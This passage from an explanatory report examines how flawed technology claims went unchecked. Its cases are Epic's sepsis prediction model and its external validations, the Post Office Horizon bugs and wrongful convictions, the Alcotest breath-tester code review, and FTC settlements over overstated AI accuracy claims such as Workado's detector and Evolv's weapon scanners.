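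There is no public evidence yet that any maker has gained sales this way. Medtronic's system was not on sale when the company announced its clearance. The timing suggests that public attention and new standards prompted this competition, because makers could have run the same tests and advertised good results at any time since the 1980s.

### Why the error lasted for decades

Anyone who read the anaesthesia journals could have learned of the bias, so detection was not the main obstacle. But awareness varied among doctors. Some anaesthetists regarded the bias as settled science and a likely examination question. A critical-care doctor writing for EMCrit, a medical blog, had vaguely heard of the problem but assumed that it affected only older devices. He wrote that the two laboratory studies had been "largely ignored" for 13 years.

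Doctors could not easily correct that impression from experience. An oximeter that reads 93% when the patient's true oxygen saturation is 87% looks the same as one that is working, and a doctor who sees a reassuring number has less reason to order the blood test that would reveal the error. Patients with dark skin bore most of the risk but had no say in which devices hospitals bought.

Makers had little reason to act on their own. A company that recruited 150 volunteers would have paid far more for testing than a rival that recruited ten, and might have found a problem it then had to fix, yet both devices would have received the same clearance. Makers could therefore pass the official test without solving the problem. The same weakness appeared in the case of a sepsis prediction tool that did worse in hospitals than its maker reported.

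The evidence that persuaded regulators had been available for years. Half of Sjoding's study used hospital records from 2014 and 2015, and the analysis involved little more than matching two sets of readings and separating patients by race. Joint registries compare hip implants every year, but no organisation was responsible for publishing similar comparisons of oximeters.

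## A sepsis prediction tool that did worse in hospitals than its maker reported

Epic Systems, a leading American vendor of health records software, released the Epic Sepsis Model in 2018 to warn hospital staff when a patient may be developing sepsis. Anyone can buy and test a pulse oximeter, but this tool runs only inside hospitals' record software, so researchers could not check it without a customer's cooperation. In June 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan, whose hospital used the tool, reported that it performed far worse there than Epic had told its customers.

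### How it reached hundreds of hospitals

In sepsis, the body's reaction to an infection damages its own organs. About one in three patients who die in American hospitals has it. Early treatment saves lives, but the first signs resemble those of many other illnesses. Epic's model uses data already in a patient's record to calculate a risk score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. When the score reaches a threshold the hospital has chosen, the software can alert a nurse or doctor.

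Epic developed the model using data from more than 400,000 patient visits and stays at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation. By 2021, 56% of US hospitals and health systems used Epic's software, and they could switch on the sepsis model without connecting a separate product to their records. Researchers had built many other sepsis models, but few hospitals adopted them.

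Epic did not need a regulator's approval to release the model. A 2016 law excludes some software that advises doctors from the FDA's device rules if doctors can review the basis for the advice themselves. The FDA had not yet settled how the exclusion applied to risk scores, and vendors sold them without review. Hospitals' record software needed federal certification, but at the time the certification did not cover the accuracy of the software's predictions.

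### What the accuracy figure means

Epic told customers that the model had an *area under the curve* (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83. AUC is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model would score 1.

To calculate it, researchers pair every patient who had sepsis with every patient who did not:

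AUC = pairs in which the sepsis patient scored higher / all pairs

Suppose two patients with sepsis score 8 and 3, and three patients without it score 5, 2 and 1. The patient with 8 outranks all three, and the patient with 3 outranks two of them. That makes five correct pairs out of six, or an AUC of 0.83. A tied pair would count as half.

AUC does not depend on where a hospital sets its threshold, so it is useful for comparing models, but a hospital cannot use it to estimate how many false alarms to expect.

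### The Michigan test

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, studied 27,697 patients who had 38,455 hospitalisations between December 2018 and October 2019. The model's AUC was 0.63. With the alert threshold at 6, it missed 67% of sepsis cases and raised alerts in 18% of hospitalisations. The paper's totals are enough to fill in the rest:

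| Hospitalisations | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 843 | 1,709 | 2,552 |
| No sepsis | 6,128 | 29,775 | 35,903 |
| Total | 6,971 | 31,484 | 38,455 |

Staff would have had to check about eight patients with alerts to find each case of sepsis (6,971/843 ≈ 8.3). Checking the same number of patients at random would have found about 460 cases rather than 843, so the model did better than chance. The figure of eight counts each patient once, however often their score crossed the threshold. Healthcare Innovation reported that if staff had responded every time, looking for sepsis in the next four hours, they would have needed 109 evaluations to find each case.

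Most of the 843 patients would have gained little from an alert, because doctors gave them antibiotics in time anyway. Only 183 did not get timely antibiotics, so the tool flagged 38 patients for each one whom an alert might have helped. Doctors also treated about 60% of the 1,709 patients the tool missed in time.

Epic disputed the study's conclusions, saying that its system had helped save thousands of lives and that Michigan had set a low threshold, which produces more false alarms. But Michigan's threshold of 6 was within the range Epic recommended, and a higher one would have missed even more cases and left the AUC unchanged. Epic also cited a study of 11,500 patients at Prisma Health in South Carolina, in which the system was associated with a 4% fall in deaths among sepsis patients. The study is relevant because even an inaccurate alert may prompt staff to look more carefully, but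 an association can't show that the model caused the fall.

### Sepsis by whose definition

Much of the gap may come from how Epic and the Michigan team defined sepsis. Epic counted patients whose hospitals had billed for sepsis, and dated its onset to when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used criteria closer to those of the federal health agencies and ignored scores calculated after a clinician had intervened.

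Karandeep Singh, a co-author, said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis was not wrong. He objected that billing codes are an imprecise guide to who has sepsis, because hospitals and departments bill differently. On his account, Epic used an unsuitable test but did not commit fraud.

How well a model appears to predict sepsis can depend a lot on how sepsis is defined. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) compared scores from Epic's revised model at the Mass General Brigham hospitals with three established definitions. The AUC was 0.94 under the definition based on Medicare's quality measure, 0.89 under the one most common in research and 0.85 under the one used for public health surveillance. That range of 0.09 is wide, but smaller than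 the gap of 0.13 to 0.20 between Epic's figures and Michigan's.

A hospital wants a warning before its doctors suspect sepsis, but Epic had trained the model to predict when they would act on a suspicion. The original model also used antibiotics as an input, so a doctor who ordered them could raise the score that was supposed to alert the doctor. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) lists the use of this input among the likely reasons for the model's poor results.

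Fahad Kamran and colleagues tested this in 2024 on 77,582 Michigan hospitalisations. The original model had an AUC of 0.62 when they used all scores from before a patient met the criteria for sepsis. When they also excluded scores from after doctors had started to act, the AUC fell to 0.47, which is no better than chance. This is the lowest of the earlier results that *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites.

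### Other hospitals and other Epic models

Michigan's hospital treats unusually sick patients, so its result might not have applied elsewhere. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals between 2020 and 2022. The study found that the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common. Its AUC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72 across the hospitals, so even the highest was below Epic's range.

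Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, pooled 22 independent studies of Epic's prediction tools. For the five tools with more than one study, they compared the average AUC with Epic's own figure:

| What the tool predicts | Epic's AUC | Independent AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis (original version) | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 |
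| Sudden deterioration | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Need for end-of-life care | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 |

Epic's figure for deterioration held up almost exactly, which counts against the idea that the company inflated all its results. But every difference favours Epic, which random error would not usually produce. This could happen without dishonesty, because models commonly do better on data like those their makers trained them on. Patel and colleagues warn that unfavourable studies may have gone unpublished, which would make the true averages even lower. Publication bias could also have lowered the published averages, since a famous vendor's failure is easier to publish than a routine confirmation.

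### The revised model

Epic released a second version in 2022, the year after the Michigan study. It uses a clinical definition of sepsis instead of billing codes, and each hospital system can train it on its own patients. Wong and Currey's team tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems that had trained it this way.

| | Original version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.65–0.84 | 0.82–0.92 |
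| Share of alerted patients who had sepsis | 7–14% | 13–26% |

Both rows give the range across the four systems, and the second is for a threshold that catches 60% of cases. This time the AUCs were in line with the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported. The revised model did nearly as well on scores from before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis, with an AUC of 0.80 to 0.90. But at Mass General Brigham, the AUC dropped from 0.89 to 0.75 when Dutta and colleagues used only scores from before the first order for lactate, a blood test that doctors often request when they suspect sepsis.

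The four-system study also left out some patients whom the model could not help. On Epic's advice, the researchers ignored scores from the first hour of care if a basic blood count was not yet available, and excluded patients who developed sepsis in that time. Those patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan, so a threshold that catches 60% of the remaining cases there catches only about 42% of all cases.

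Many hospitals kept the old model anyway. In May 2025, two and a half years after the new version came out, Epic reported 125 organisations using the old model and 78 using the new one, according to Dutta and colleagues. By August the new version had reached 95 organisations with 731 hospitals, but more than 100 organisations still used the old one.

### Why customers did not find the problem earlier

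Hundreds of hospitals had the data needed to repeat Michigan's test, but many have no analysts who can extract old scores, decide which patients had sepsis and work out when it began. In a 2025 paper in *Health Affairs*, Paige Nong and colleagues found that, several years after the sepsis model made the news, 61% of US hospitals using predictive models had checked the models' accuracy on local data.

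Hospitals without that capacity relied on the vendor. In 2022 California's attorney general began asking hospitals about the decision tools they bought. According to the California Department of Justice (2026), many replied that they trusted the vendor's assessment that a tool was ethical and unbiased, and that they had little insight into how it worked. At Michigan, Singh became curious about vendors' claims after the hospital asked him to chair a committee overseeing machine learning. Detecting the tool's weaker performance depended on a customer that happened to have both someone sceptical of vendors' claims and a research department.

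Staff on the wards could see false alarms but not missed cases, because the software shows nothing when it fails to recognise sepsis. They might have blamed the false alarms on their hospital's alert threshold. A hospital that tested the software itself and got a bad result had no obligation to tell anyone. Epic published its accuracy figures on a website for customers, so outside researchers could not easily compare those figures with their own.

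Competition put little pressure on Epic. A hospital unhappy with the sepsis alerts could turn them off, but it was unlikely to replace its record system because of one feature. Mass General Brigham's system cost about $1.2 billion to install. Singh pointed out that Epic makes models and controls the platform on which other developers must offer theirs, and argued that Epic's models therefore deserve more scrutiny.

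### Regulators' response

In September 2022 the FDA published guidance that listed software for detecting sepsis and alerting staff as an example of a medical device, which is subject to the agency's rules. But the FDA is not known to have made Epic withdraw its model or submit it for review. In April 2024 the agency authorised its first AI-based sepsis tool, made by another company, Prenosis. The FDA loosened its guidance on decision-support software in January 2026.

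Another part of the health department, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), tried disclosure. ONC runs the certification programme for record software, and in December 2023 it finalised a rule on predictive tools. From January 2025, vendors of certified software had to give users 31 pieces of information about each tool they supplied, including its training data, known risks, validation and performance. People called these disclosures model cards. Vendors also had to manage the tools' risks.

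These requirements will end on 28 December 2026, less than two years after they took effect. ONC removed them in a wider deregulatory rule finalised in October, which Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) describes. ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the cards, that compliance costs discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the FDA and federal anti-discrimination rules. Most public comments opposed the change. Some pointed out that the cards were mainly useful to the hospital committees that choose and monitor software, which answers ONC's first argument well. Its argument about the FDA is also weak, because many tools built into record systems fall outside the FDA's device review.

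Even so, a model card alone would probably not have revealed the sepsis model's poor performance. Vendors wrote the cards, and Epic could have truthfully reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. A careful buyer might have noticed that the figure depended on billing codes, or that nobody outside Epic had tested the model. Hospitals can still demand the same information in their contracts, although a small hospital has little leverage over a vendor of Epic's size.

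### No known lawsuit

There is no known lawsuit against Epic over the model's accuracy. A patient whose sepsis the software missed would have to show that a better tool would have changed the treatment, which would be hard to show because doctors were responsible for recognising sepsis with or without an alert. Epic is privately owned, so investors had no fall in a public share price to sue over. Rivals could in theory have sued for false advertising, but Epic's figures were arguably accurate under its own definition, and a rival would have struggled to show that those figures had lost it sales of a whole record system.

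Under the model-card rule, a vendor that knowingly put false accuracy figures on a card might also have faced a whistleblower suit like the one against eClinicalWorks. But after 28 December, certification will no longer depend on those figures.

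## The Post Office's Horizon software in the British courts

No court is known to have examined Epic's accuracy figures. British courts did hear claims about the reliability of Horizon, the Post Office's accounting software, and accepted them for well over a decade. Between 1999 and 2015 they reportedly convicted more than 900 subpostmasters, who run local post offices, of theft, fraud and false accounting on the basis of Horizon's figures. There had been only 90 such convictions in the previous 11 years, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). In December 2019 a judge ruled that the software had been unreliable.

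The Post Office brought most of these cases itself, because English law allows private prosecutions. It prosecuted an estimated 736 people between 2000 and 2014, according to Guildhall Chambers' *The Post Office* (2024). The Post Office therefore investigated its own alleged losses, chose the charges and decided which documents to show the defence.

### How Horizon produced false shortfalls

ICL, a company that Fujitsu later absorbed, built Horizon, and the Post Office installed it in branches from late 1999. Horizon recorded each transaction and calculated how much cash and stock a branch should have. Every four or five weeks, the subpostmaster counted the cash and stock. If the count was lower than Horizon's figure, the Post Office generally expected the subpostmaster to pay the difference.

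The Post Office had less reason than most customers to complain when software got the accounts wrong, because false shortfalls brought it money. The losses fell on subpostmasters, who had not chosen the software and could not replace it, so competition between software suppliers could not protect them.

Peter Fraser, the High Court judge who examined Horizon, listed 29 kinds of fault in *Summary of Bugs, Errors, Defects* (2019). Some could not affect a branch's accounts, but the four below could. Fraser's *Technical Appendix to Judgment (No.6)* (2019) explains how they worked.

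| Bug | Years | What went wrong | Known extent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Callendar Square | 2000–2010 | Horizon could record a transfer of cash within a branch twice | Several branches in most weeks, according to a Fujitsu employee in 2006 |
| Receipts and payments mismatch | 2010 | If the user pressed "cancel" while closing the accounts, a discrepancy could vanish from the screen but stay in the central records | About 60 branches |
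| Suspense account | 2010–2013 | Old entries that Horizon should have deleted reappeared a year later | 14 branches, one with a false loss of £9,799.88 |
| Dalmellington | 2010–2015 | After a faulty log-out, pressing "enter" again repeated a cash transfer | 112 possible incidents |

At Dalmellington in Scotland, a subpostmaster tried to send £8,000 to a smaller branch and Horizon recorded £32,000. The Post Office corrected the known cases of this bug, so those subpostmasters did not have to pay. However, nobody recognised the bug for five years, because its effects looked exactly like those of a person entering the same transfer several times by mistake.

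Horizon handled about six million transactions a day, the great majority of them correctly, but a system that makes one false entry per million would still make six a day. In the 2019 trial, the Post Office's lawyer suggested that a subpostmaster was more likely to be struck by lightning than to lose money through a bug. Fraser disagreed. Even if the comparison had been true of subpostmasters in general, it would have been little help in judging someone who already had an unexplained shortfall. For that person, the court needed to compare the chance of a software fault with the chance of theft or a miscount, which are also rare.

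### What the Post Office said and what it knew

The Post Office told courts that Horizon was robust. After a BBC documentary in 2015, it also told subpostmasters there was "no evidence" that computer faults had caused money to go missing. In *Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"* (Fraser, 2019), the judge found this statement factually incorrect.

Fujitsu's staff had recorded faults for years. In February 2006 one wrote that the Callendar Square problem had "been around for years". Fraser found records in which Fujitsu employees debated whether to tell the Post Office or subpostmasters about a bug, and others in which they blamed user error after evidence had ruled it out. In July 2016 the Post Office's chief executive asked for a report on the Dalmellington bug, but later that day a senior manager told staff to "stand down". That month the board approved a strategy that described the Post Office's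 IT as not fit for purpose, while its lawyers wrote to claimants saying that human error or dishonesty was the most likely cause of shortfalls.

The Post Office could often have checked a disputed transaction. Fujitsu kept a secure record, called the audit data, of every keystroke in every branch, but the Post Office usually relied on a less complete set of management data. In October 2012 the management data appeared to show that a subpostmaster in Lepton had reversed a £76.09 bill payment. He paid the money but denied making the reversal and brought in a forensic accountant. A Fujitsu engineer checked the audit data and found that the subpostmaster was right. Fujitsu charged for such requests above a yearly allowance, and some Post Office documents suggest that the cost discouraged staff from making them.

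The Post Office's auditor, Ernst & Young, warned in 2011 that some users could alter reports that the Post Office might rely on as evidence. Ernst & Young gave this useful warning to the Post Office, but not to the people the Post Office was prosecuting.

### Presuming that the computer was right

Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 had given defendants some protection. Prosecutors could use a computer record only if they showed that the computer had been working properly, or that any fault had not affected the record. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises the government on legal reform, recommended abolishing this rule, and Parliament did so in 1999.

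That left computers under an older presumption that judges had applied to devices such as traffic lights and speedometers. Courts assume a machine was working unless there is evidence that it was not. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains that the defendant can rebut the presumption by showing that the software may have been faulty, and the prosecution must then prove it worked. The change took effect in 2000, while the Post Office was still installing Horizon.

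The presumption is reasonable for a traffic light, since other drivers can say whether it was stuck on green. But a subpostmaster saw only one branch's transactions, and Horizon did not warn users about bugs. The best evidence was in Fujitsu's "known error log" and its repair records, which defendants had never seen and mostly did not know existed. Defendants needed those records to challenge the presumption, but no one would take a request for the records seriously until the defendants had given the court a reason to doubt the software.

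Section 69 might not have protected the subpostmasters either. In 1993 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, accepted a store detective's assurance that a shop's tills were working. Fujitsu employees would surely have given similar assurances about Horizon, as they did in many prosecutions even without section 69. A rule that forced prosecutors to hand over the fault records would have helped more.

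### Seema Misra's trial

Seema Misra took over the post office in West Byfleet, Surrey, in 2005. In January 2008 auditors found a shortfall of about £74,600, and the Post Office charged her with theft. She admitted false accounting, because she had signed accounts that did not match the cash in the branch, but denied stealing. The case reached a jury in October 2010.

Misra had more help than most defendants. Her expert witness, Charles McLachlan, suggested several ways Horizon might have produced the shortfall, but he did not have the records to show that any of them had happened. Her lawyers repeatedly asked for more information about faults and argued that the trial would be unfair without it, but the judges let the trial go ahead.

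Gareth Jenkins, a Fujitsu engineer, gave evidence for the prosecution. The jury heard about the Callendar Square bug, but he said that Fujitsu had fixed it in 2006. (Fraser later found that its effects lasted until 2010.) The jury did not hear about the receipts and payments mismatch bug, although Jenkins had written a report on it dated 29 September, less than two weeks before the trial. That bug was in a newer version of Horizon that Misra had never used, so it can't explain her shortfall. Evidence of it would still have shown jurors that Horizon could corrupt a branch's accounts without telling the user. Notes from a meeting between Fujitsu and the Post Office around that time record a warning that news of the bug could affect current court cases.

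The prosecution argued that a system used in thousands of branches had to be robust. The jury convicted Misra, who was pregnant, and the judge sentenced her to 15 months in prison. A Post Office lawyer then wrote to colleagues that he hoped the result would stop other defendants "jumping on the Horizon bashing bandwagon". Jenkins later told the public inquiry that nobody had properly explained an expert witness's duties to him.

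### How 555 claimants got the records

Subpostmasters who fought alone in the civil courts did no better. In 2007 the High Court ordered Lee Castleton, who could not afford a lawyer, to repay a shortfall of about £26,000. It also ordered him to pay £321,000 towards the Post Office's costs, and he went bankrupt.

Alan Bates, a former subpostmaster who had disputed Horizon's figures since 2000, organised a group that eventually included 555 claimants. Therium, a company that pays for lawsuits in return for a share of the proceeds, financed their case. They filed the first claim in April 2016, and *Bates v Post Office* went to trial in stages. In March 2019, after losing the first stage, on subpostmasters' contracts, the Post Office asked Mr Justice Fraser to step down, alleging bias. He refused, but the application delayed the trial about Horizon.

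The argument over the known error log shows how easily the case could have failed. At a hearing in October 2017, the Post Office resisted handing over the log. Its lawyer called it "a complete red herring" and, relying on what Fujitsu had said, described the contents as problems such as a printer that needed a kick. He also argued that the log belonged to Fujitsu and was outside the Post Office's control, but suggested letting the experts inspect it as a compromise.

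The claimants' expert, Jason Coyne, went to Fujitsu's premises and found that the log recorded many faults that could affect branch accounts. Its entries referred to a second set of records, called PEAKs, which tracked the work on each fault. The Post Office disclosed more than 218,000 of these in September 2018, two weeks before the experts' reports were due. Another 5,000 versions of log entries arrived after the trial ended, because Fujitsu had wrongly said it no longer had them.

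Fraser also read the Post Office's contract with Fujitsu, which gave the Post Office a right to Fujitsu's records for use in court cases, including prosecutions. He thought this clause had probably been there since 2006. If so, the Post Office could have obtained the log for Misra's trial in 2010.

Once they had the records, the two sides' experts agreed on a good deal. Even the Post Office's expert, Robert Worden, accepted that there was strong evidence of at least 12 bugs that had caused lasting errors in branch accounts. Richard Roll, a former Fujitsu employee, helped establish that Fujitsu staff could change branch data remotely. Fraser concluded that the original Horizon was "not remotely robust" and that its 2010 replacement was only slightly better. He accepted that the version introduced in 2017 was much more reliable, so Fujitsu had largely fixed the software before the court rejected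 the claims about it.

The Post Office settled for £57.75 million just before Fraser published his ruling. About £46 million went on legal costs and the funder's return, leaving roughly £12 million for the claimants. That was little more than £20,000 each, far less than many had lost.

### Quashed convictions and an unfinished review

Fraser's ruling gave convicted subpostmasters the evidence they had lacked. In April 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 of the 42 convictions before it, including Misra's, in *Josephine Hamilton and Others v Post Office Limited* (2021). It held that the Post Office had failed to investigate Horizon properly and had in effect reversed the burden of proof, according to Cornerstone Barristers' *Court of Appeal Overturns 39 Convictions*. A barrister had advised the Post Office in July 2013 that Jenkins had failed to tell courts about bugs he knew of, but the Post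 Office did not pass this on to the people his evidence had helped to convict.

By January 2024 the courts had overturned only about 95 convictions. That month a television drama about Bates caused a public outcry, and the government announced a law to clear most of the others at once. The Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Act took effect on 24 May 2024. It left out cases brought by the benefits department, which prosecuted about 100 subpostmasters. Reviews of those cases were still unfinished in July 2026, according to Computer Weekly's *'It beggars belief' as DWP 'drags its heels' over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026).

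The public inquiry, led by the retired judge Wyn Williams, published its first volume in July 2025. Williams found that some Post Office employees, including senior ones, knew or should have known that the original Horizon could make errors, yet the Post Office maintained the fiction that Horizon's data was always accurate. He also found a real possibility that 13 people had killed themselves as a result of the scandal. By then the government had paid more than £1 billion in compensation to over 7,000 people, far more than the lawsuit had won. The Cabinet Office's *Post Office (Horizon) Inquiry* (2026), last updated in October 2026, tracks what the government has done about the inquiry's recommendations.

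The presumption is still in force. The Ministry of Justice consulted on it between January and April 2025 and promised to summarise the responses, but it does not appear to have published a decision. Probable Futures, an academic project at Northumbria University, told the ministry that prosecutors and software developers should have to prove that a system is reliable. The ministry suggested that any reform should cover software-generated evidence, including AI output, but exclude material that a device merely records. It put breathalyser readings in the second group, which is hard to defend given what an American court found inside a breath tester.

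### A breath tester's source code in New Jersey

In *State v. Jane H. Chun, et al* (Hoens, 2008), 20 people accused of drink-driving challenged the Alcotest 7110, a device that police used across most of New Jersey. The state had to prove that the device was scientifically reliable before it could use the results, whereas English defendants had to find evidence against Horizon. The state's Supreme Court suspended many drink-driving cases while the challenge was pending, so prosecutors had good reason to want it resolved.

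The manufacturer, Draeger, at first refused to disclose the source code, so a retired judge had to rely on tests that fed the machine samples of known alcohol content. He found the machine reliable. Draeger joined the case in March 2007, and the court sent the matter back so that independent experts could examine the code.

They found a real error. The device takes two readings of each breath, one with infrared light and one with a fuel cell, and reports the lowest valid reading. If the first two breaths' results are too far apart, the person gives a third breath, making six readings. But a programmer had left room for only four in one part of the calculation, so the device could lose the second breath's fuel-cell reading.

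In an invented example, the first breath gives readings of 0.095 and 0.096, the second 0.081 and 0.079, and the third 0.082 and 0.083. The first breath is out of line with the others, so the result should be 0.079, which the device truncates to 0.07. If the device overlooks the 0.079 reading, it uses 0.081 and reports 0.08, which is the legal limit. Tests with known samples could easily miss this error because it only mattered when someone gave a third breath.

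The experts did not find everything. Near the end of his testimony, a Draeger programmer said that the software sometimes adjusted the fuel-cell reading towards the infrared one to compensate for an ageing cell. The court considered this sound but acknowledged that it undercut Draeger's marketing, which had presented the two measurements as independent. The court also learned that someone had disabled a function that shut the device down after a serious failure.

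The judges still held that the Alcotest was generally reliable. A defence expert had alleged thousands of programming errors, most of which they dismissed as matters of style. But they ordered the state to recalculate every result based on three breaths and to recheck those based on two against a stricter limit on how far the readings could differ. The state also had to have the devices recalibrated every six months instead of every year and give detailed public notice of future software changes. Draeger had to fix the error, restore the shutdown function and offer training to defence lawyers.

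Draeger wrote a corrected version of the software, but the police never received it. The state said the new version would make the state's database of test results unusable, and in *State v. Chun* (2013) the Supreme Court of New Jersey let police keep the old software and correct its results with worksheets. Reading the code also could not prevent mistakes by the people who maintained the machines. A police sergeant skipped a required temperature check during calibration, which undermined more than 20,000 cases, according to the law-firm article *Over 20,000 DWI Charges Undermined by Alcotest, NJ Supreme Court Rules*.

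### Whether the system worked in the end

In the courts' defence, a court did expose Horizon. Journalists had reported subpostmasters' complaints since 2009, and forensic accountants had raised doubts in 2013, but neither could force Fujitsu to open its records. Fraser could order disclosure, and lawyers could question Fujitsu's staff under oath. Probably no one else could have obtained so much evidence, and the same is true of the internal documents that came out in the hip-implant trials.

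However, the courts had the same power to demand documents in 2010, and it did little to help Misra. The *Bates* claimants, unlike Misra, could afford to keep asking. The settlement came to about £104,000 per claimant before costs, so it took roughly 440 claimants just to cover the £46 million in costs. A smaller group might have run a cheaper case, but it would have needed much the same records and experts to understand Horizon. Software that wrongly incriminated 50 people could have gone unchallenged because no funder would have expected a profit.

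The New Jersey court reached the source code in just over two years, with only 20 defendants, because the state had to prove its case and prosecutions were on hold until it did. English courts could adopt part of that approach without going back to section 69. When a defendant disputes a computer's figures, the court could require the prosecution to produce the relevant fault log and original transaction data or drop the evidence. This would add costs to every disputed case, and prosecutors would reasonably want exceptions for routine records. But Fujitsu already had the log and the keystroke records, and examining them would have cost far less than the compensation the government is now paying.

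## Legal action over claims about AI accuracy

US advertising law puts the burden on the seller to support its claims, whereas English courts presumed that Horizon worked and left subpostmasters to show otherwise. A company that advertises an AI product as 98% accurate must already have good evidence for the figure, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, can act if it doesn't. Investors can also sue a company that misled them about its AI, but they usually have to prove much more.

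### The evidence rule

The FTC Act bans "unfair or deceptive" business practices. The FTC's *Notice of Penalty Offenses Concerning Substantiation of Product Claims* includes among these making an objective claim about a product without having a "reasonable basis" for it at the time. An FTC policy statement applies this requirement to both advertising agencies and the companies that hire them. Claims about health or safety need scientific evidence.

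A company breaks the FTC's rule if it makes an objective claim without adequate evidence. The FTC doesn't have to show that the claim was false, or that the company knew it was. A company can therefore break the rule by honestly relying on an unsuitable test, or by guessing a figure that a later test confirms. Puffery is still allowed because it makes no objective claim.

### Workado's 98%

Workado, an Arizona company formerly called Content at Scale AI, offered a tool for detecting AI-written text. It aimed the tool mainly at marketers, students and other writers, and warned them that search engines and professors might penalize text that looked AI-written. A basic version was free, and for about a year the company also sold unlimited use for $49 a month. Workado claimed on its website that the tool was 98.3% accurate on text from ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude and Bard, and that it was trained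 on blog posts, Wikipedia entries and essays.

According to the FTC's *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*, the company had not built, trained or tested the AI model behind its tool. It used a free model from Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models. Two Norwegian students had made the model for a bachelor's thesis on detecting machine-written academic work, and had trained it only on summaries of research papers, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. Sivesind and Winje's *Machine-generated text-detection by fine-tuning of language models* reported 98.2% accuracy on this kind of text, almost exactly the figure Workado advertised for all kinds of writing.

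The students had also tested the model on non-academic text and published the results. Its best accuracy there was 74.5%, and it recognised only 53.2% of the AI-written texts.

When the FTC announced the case in April 2025, it put the tool's accuracy on general text at 53%, and an official said the product "did no better than a coin toss". The comparison is too harsh, because accuracy also counts the human-written texts that a detector gets right. If the students' figures of 53% and 74.5% both come from a test on 100 AI-written and 100 human-written texts, the model caught 53 of the AI-written texts and got 149 of the 200 right overall, so it correctly identified about 96 of the human-written ones. Coin tosses would get about 100 right and wrongly flag about 50 human-written texts, compared with about four for the model.

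The tool was still far less accurate than advertised, and its errors were the kind that mattered most to marketers. It would have labeled nearly half of the AI-written web pages it checked as human-written.

The earliest dated advertisement in the FTC's complaint is from October 2023, so the detection lag was at least 18 months. The students' results were public, but customers could look them up only if they knew which model Workado used. Workado's advertisements ran until about June 2024, and it had dropped the claim by the time the public learned of the case.

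### What the order required

The FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025) describes a settlement that bars the company from making claims about how well its AI detectors work without reliable evidence. Workado must keep that evidence, describe it on its website within a day of making a claim, and email customers about the settlement. The order lasts 20 years, and each breach can cost the company up to $53,088.

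The evidence also has to be up to date every time Workado repeats a claim. According to CyberScoop's *Workado settles with FTC over allegations it inflated its AI detectors' capabilities*, this means the company must keep testing its detector as new AI models come out. That is a stricter standard than SPEC applies to processors, whose scores stay on its website for years.

Workado admitted no wrongdoing and, as Truth in Advertising notes, did not have to pay anything. It also did not have to let anyone else test its product. EPIC (2025), a privacy group, had asked the FTC to ban further claims unless an independent tester had verified them, because ordinary customers cannot check them. The FTC considered two public comments and then approved the order 3–0. The order became final on 28 August 2025, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC's AI Crackdown Continues*.

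### Weapon scanners, face recognition and clinical summaries

Three other settlements also concerned specific claims about what an AI product could do.

| | Evolv | IntelliVision | Pieces Technologies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | Walk-through weapon scanners | Face-recognition software | Summaries of patients' records |
| Claim | Detects all weapons | "Zero gender or racial bias" and among the most accurate | Severe errors in less than 0.001% of output |
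| Contrary evidence | Caught 58% of knives in a field test | Error rates differed by sex and region of birth, and its accuracy was outside the top 100 | No public measurement |
| Who measured it first | A university centre, with Evolv's involvement | NIST, the US standards agency | Only the company, as far as is known |
| Settlement | November 2024, with the FTC | December 2024, with the FTC | September 2024, with Texas |
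| Main remedy | Some schools could cancel their contracts | No accuracy or bias claims without reliable testing | Limits on advertising for five years |

Evolv's scanners were in more than 800 US schools. According to the FTC, the company said the scanners ignored harmless objects and cut labour costs by 70% compared with metal detectors. In October 2022 a scanner missed a seven-inch knife that was later used to stab a student. School officials then raised the sensitivity, and the false-alarm rate reached 50%.

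A centre at the University of Southern Mississippi tested Evolv's scanners at a stadium in 2021. Evolv released a 25-page report with fairly good results but withheld a 52-page version that included the poor result for knives. The university mistakenly sent the longer report to IPVM, a firm that investigates security equipment, in response to a public-records request. IPVM published it in autumn 2022, according to NBC Chicago's *FTC finds Evolv 'made false claims,' 'misrepresented' weapons detectors' capabilities*. The BBC also reported the results that year.

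Evolv had described the centre as fully independent. The FTC alleged that the company had helped design the test, worked with the centre to remove negative findings from the report, and sponsored lunches at its conferences. The alleged editing goes beyond the usual risk that an auditor paid by the company it inspects will leave out bad news.

Schools still bought the scanners after IPVM published the full results. Ohio's largest school district signed a $3 million contract months later, in early 2023. The FTC settlement came almost two years after that contract. It let certain schools cancel contracts they had signed between April 2022 and June 2023, but they got back none of the money they had already paid.

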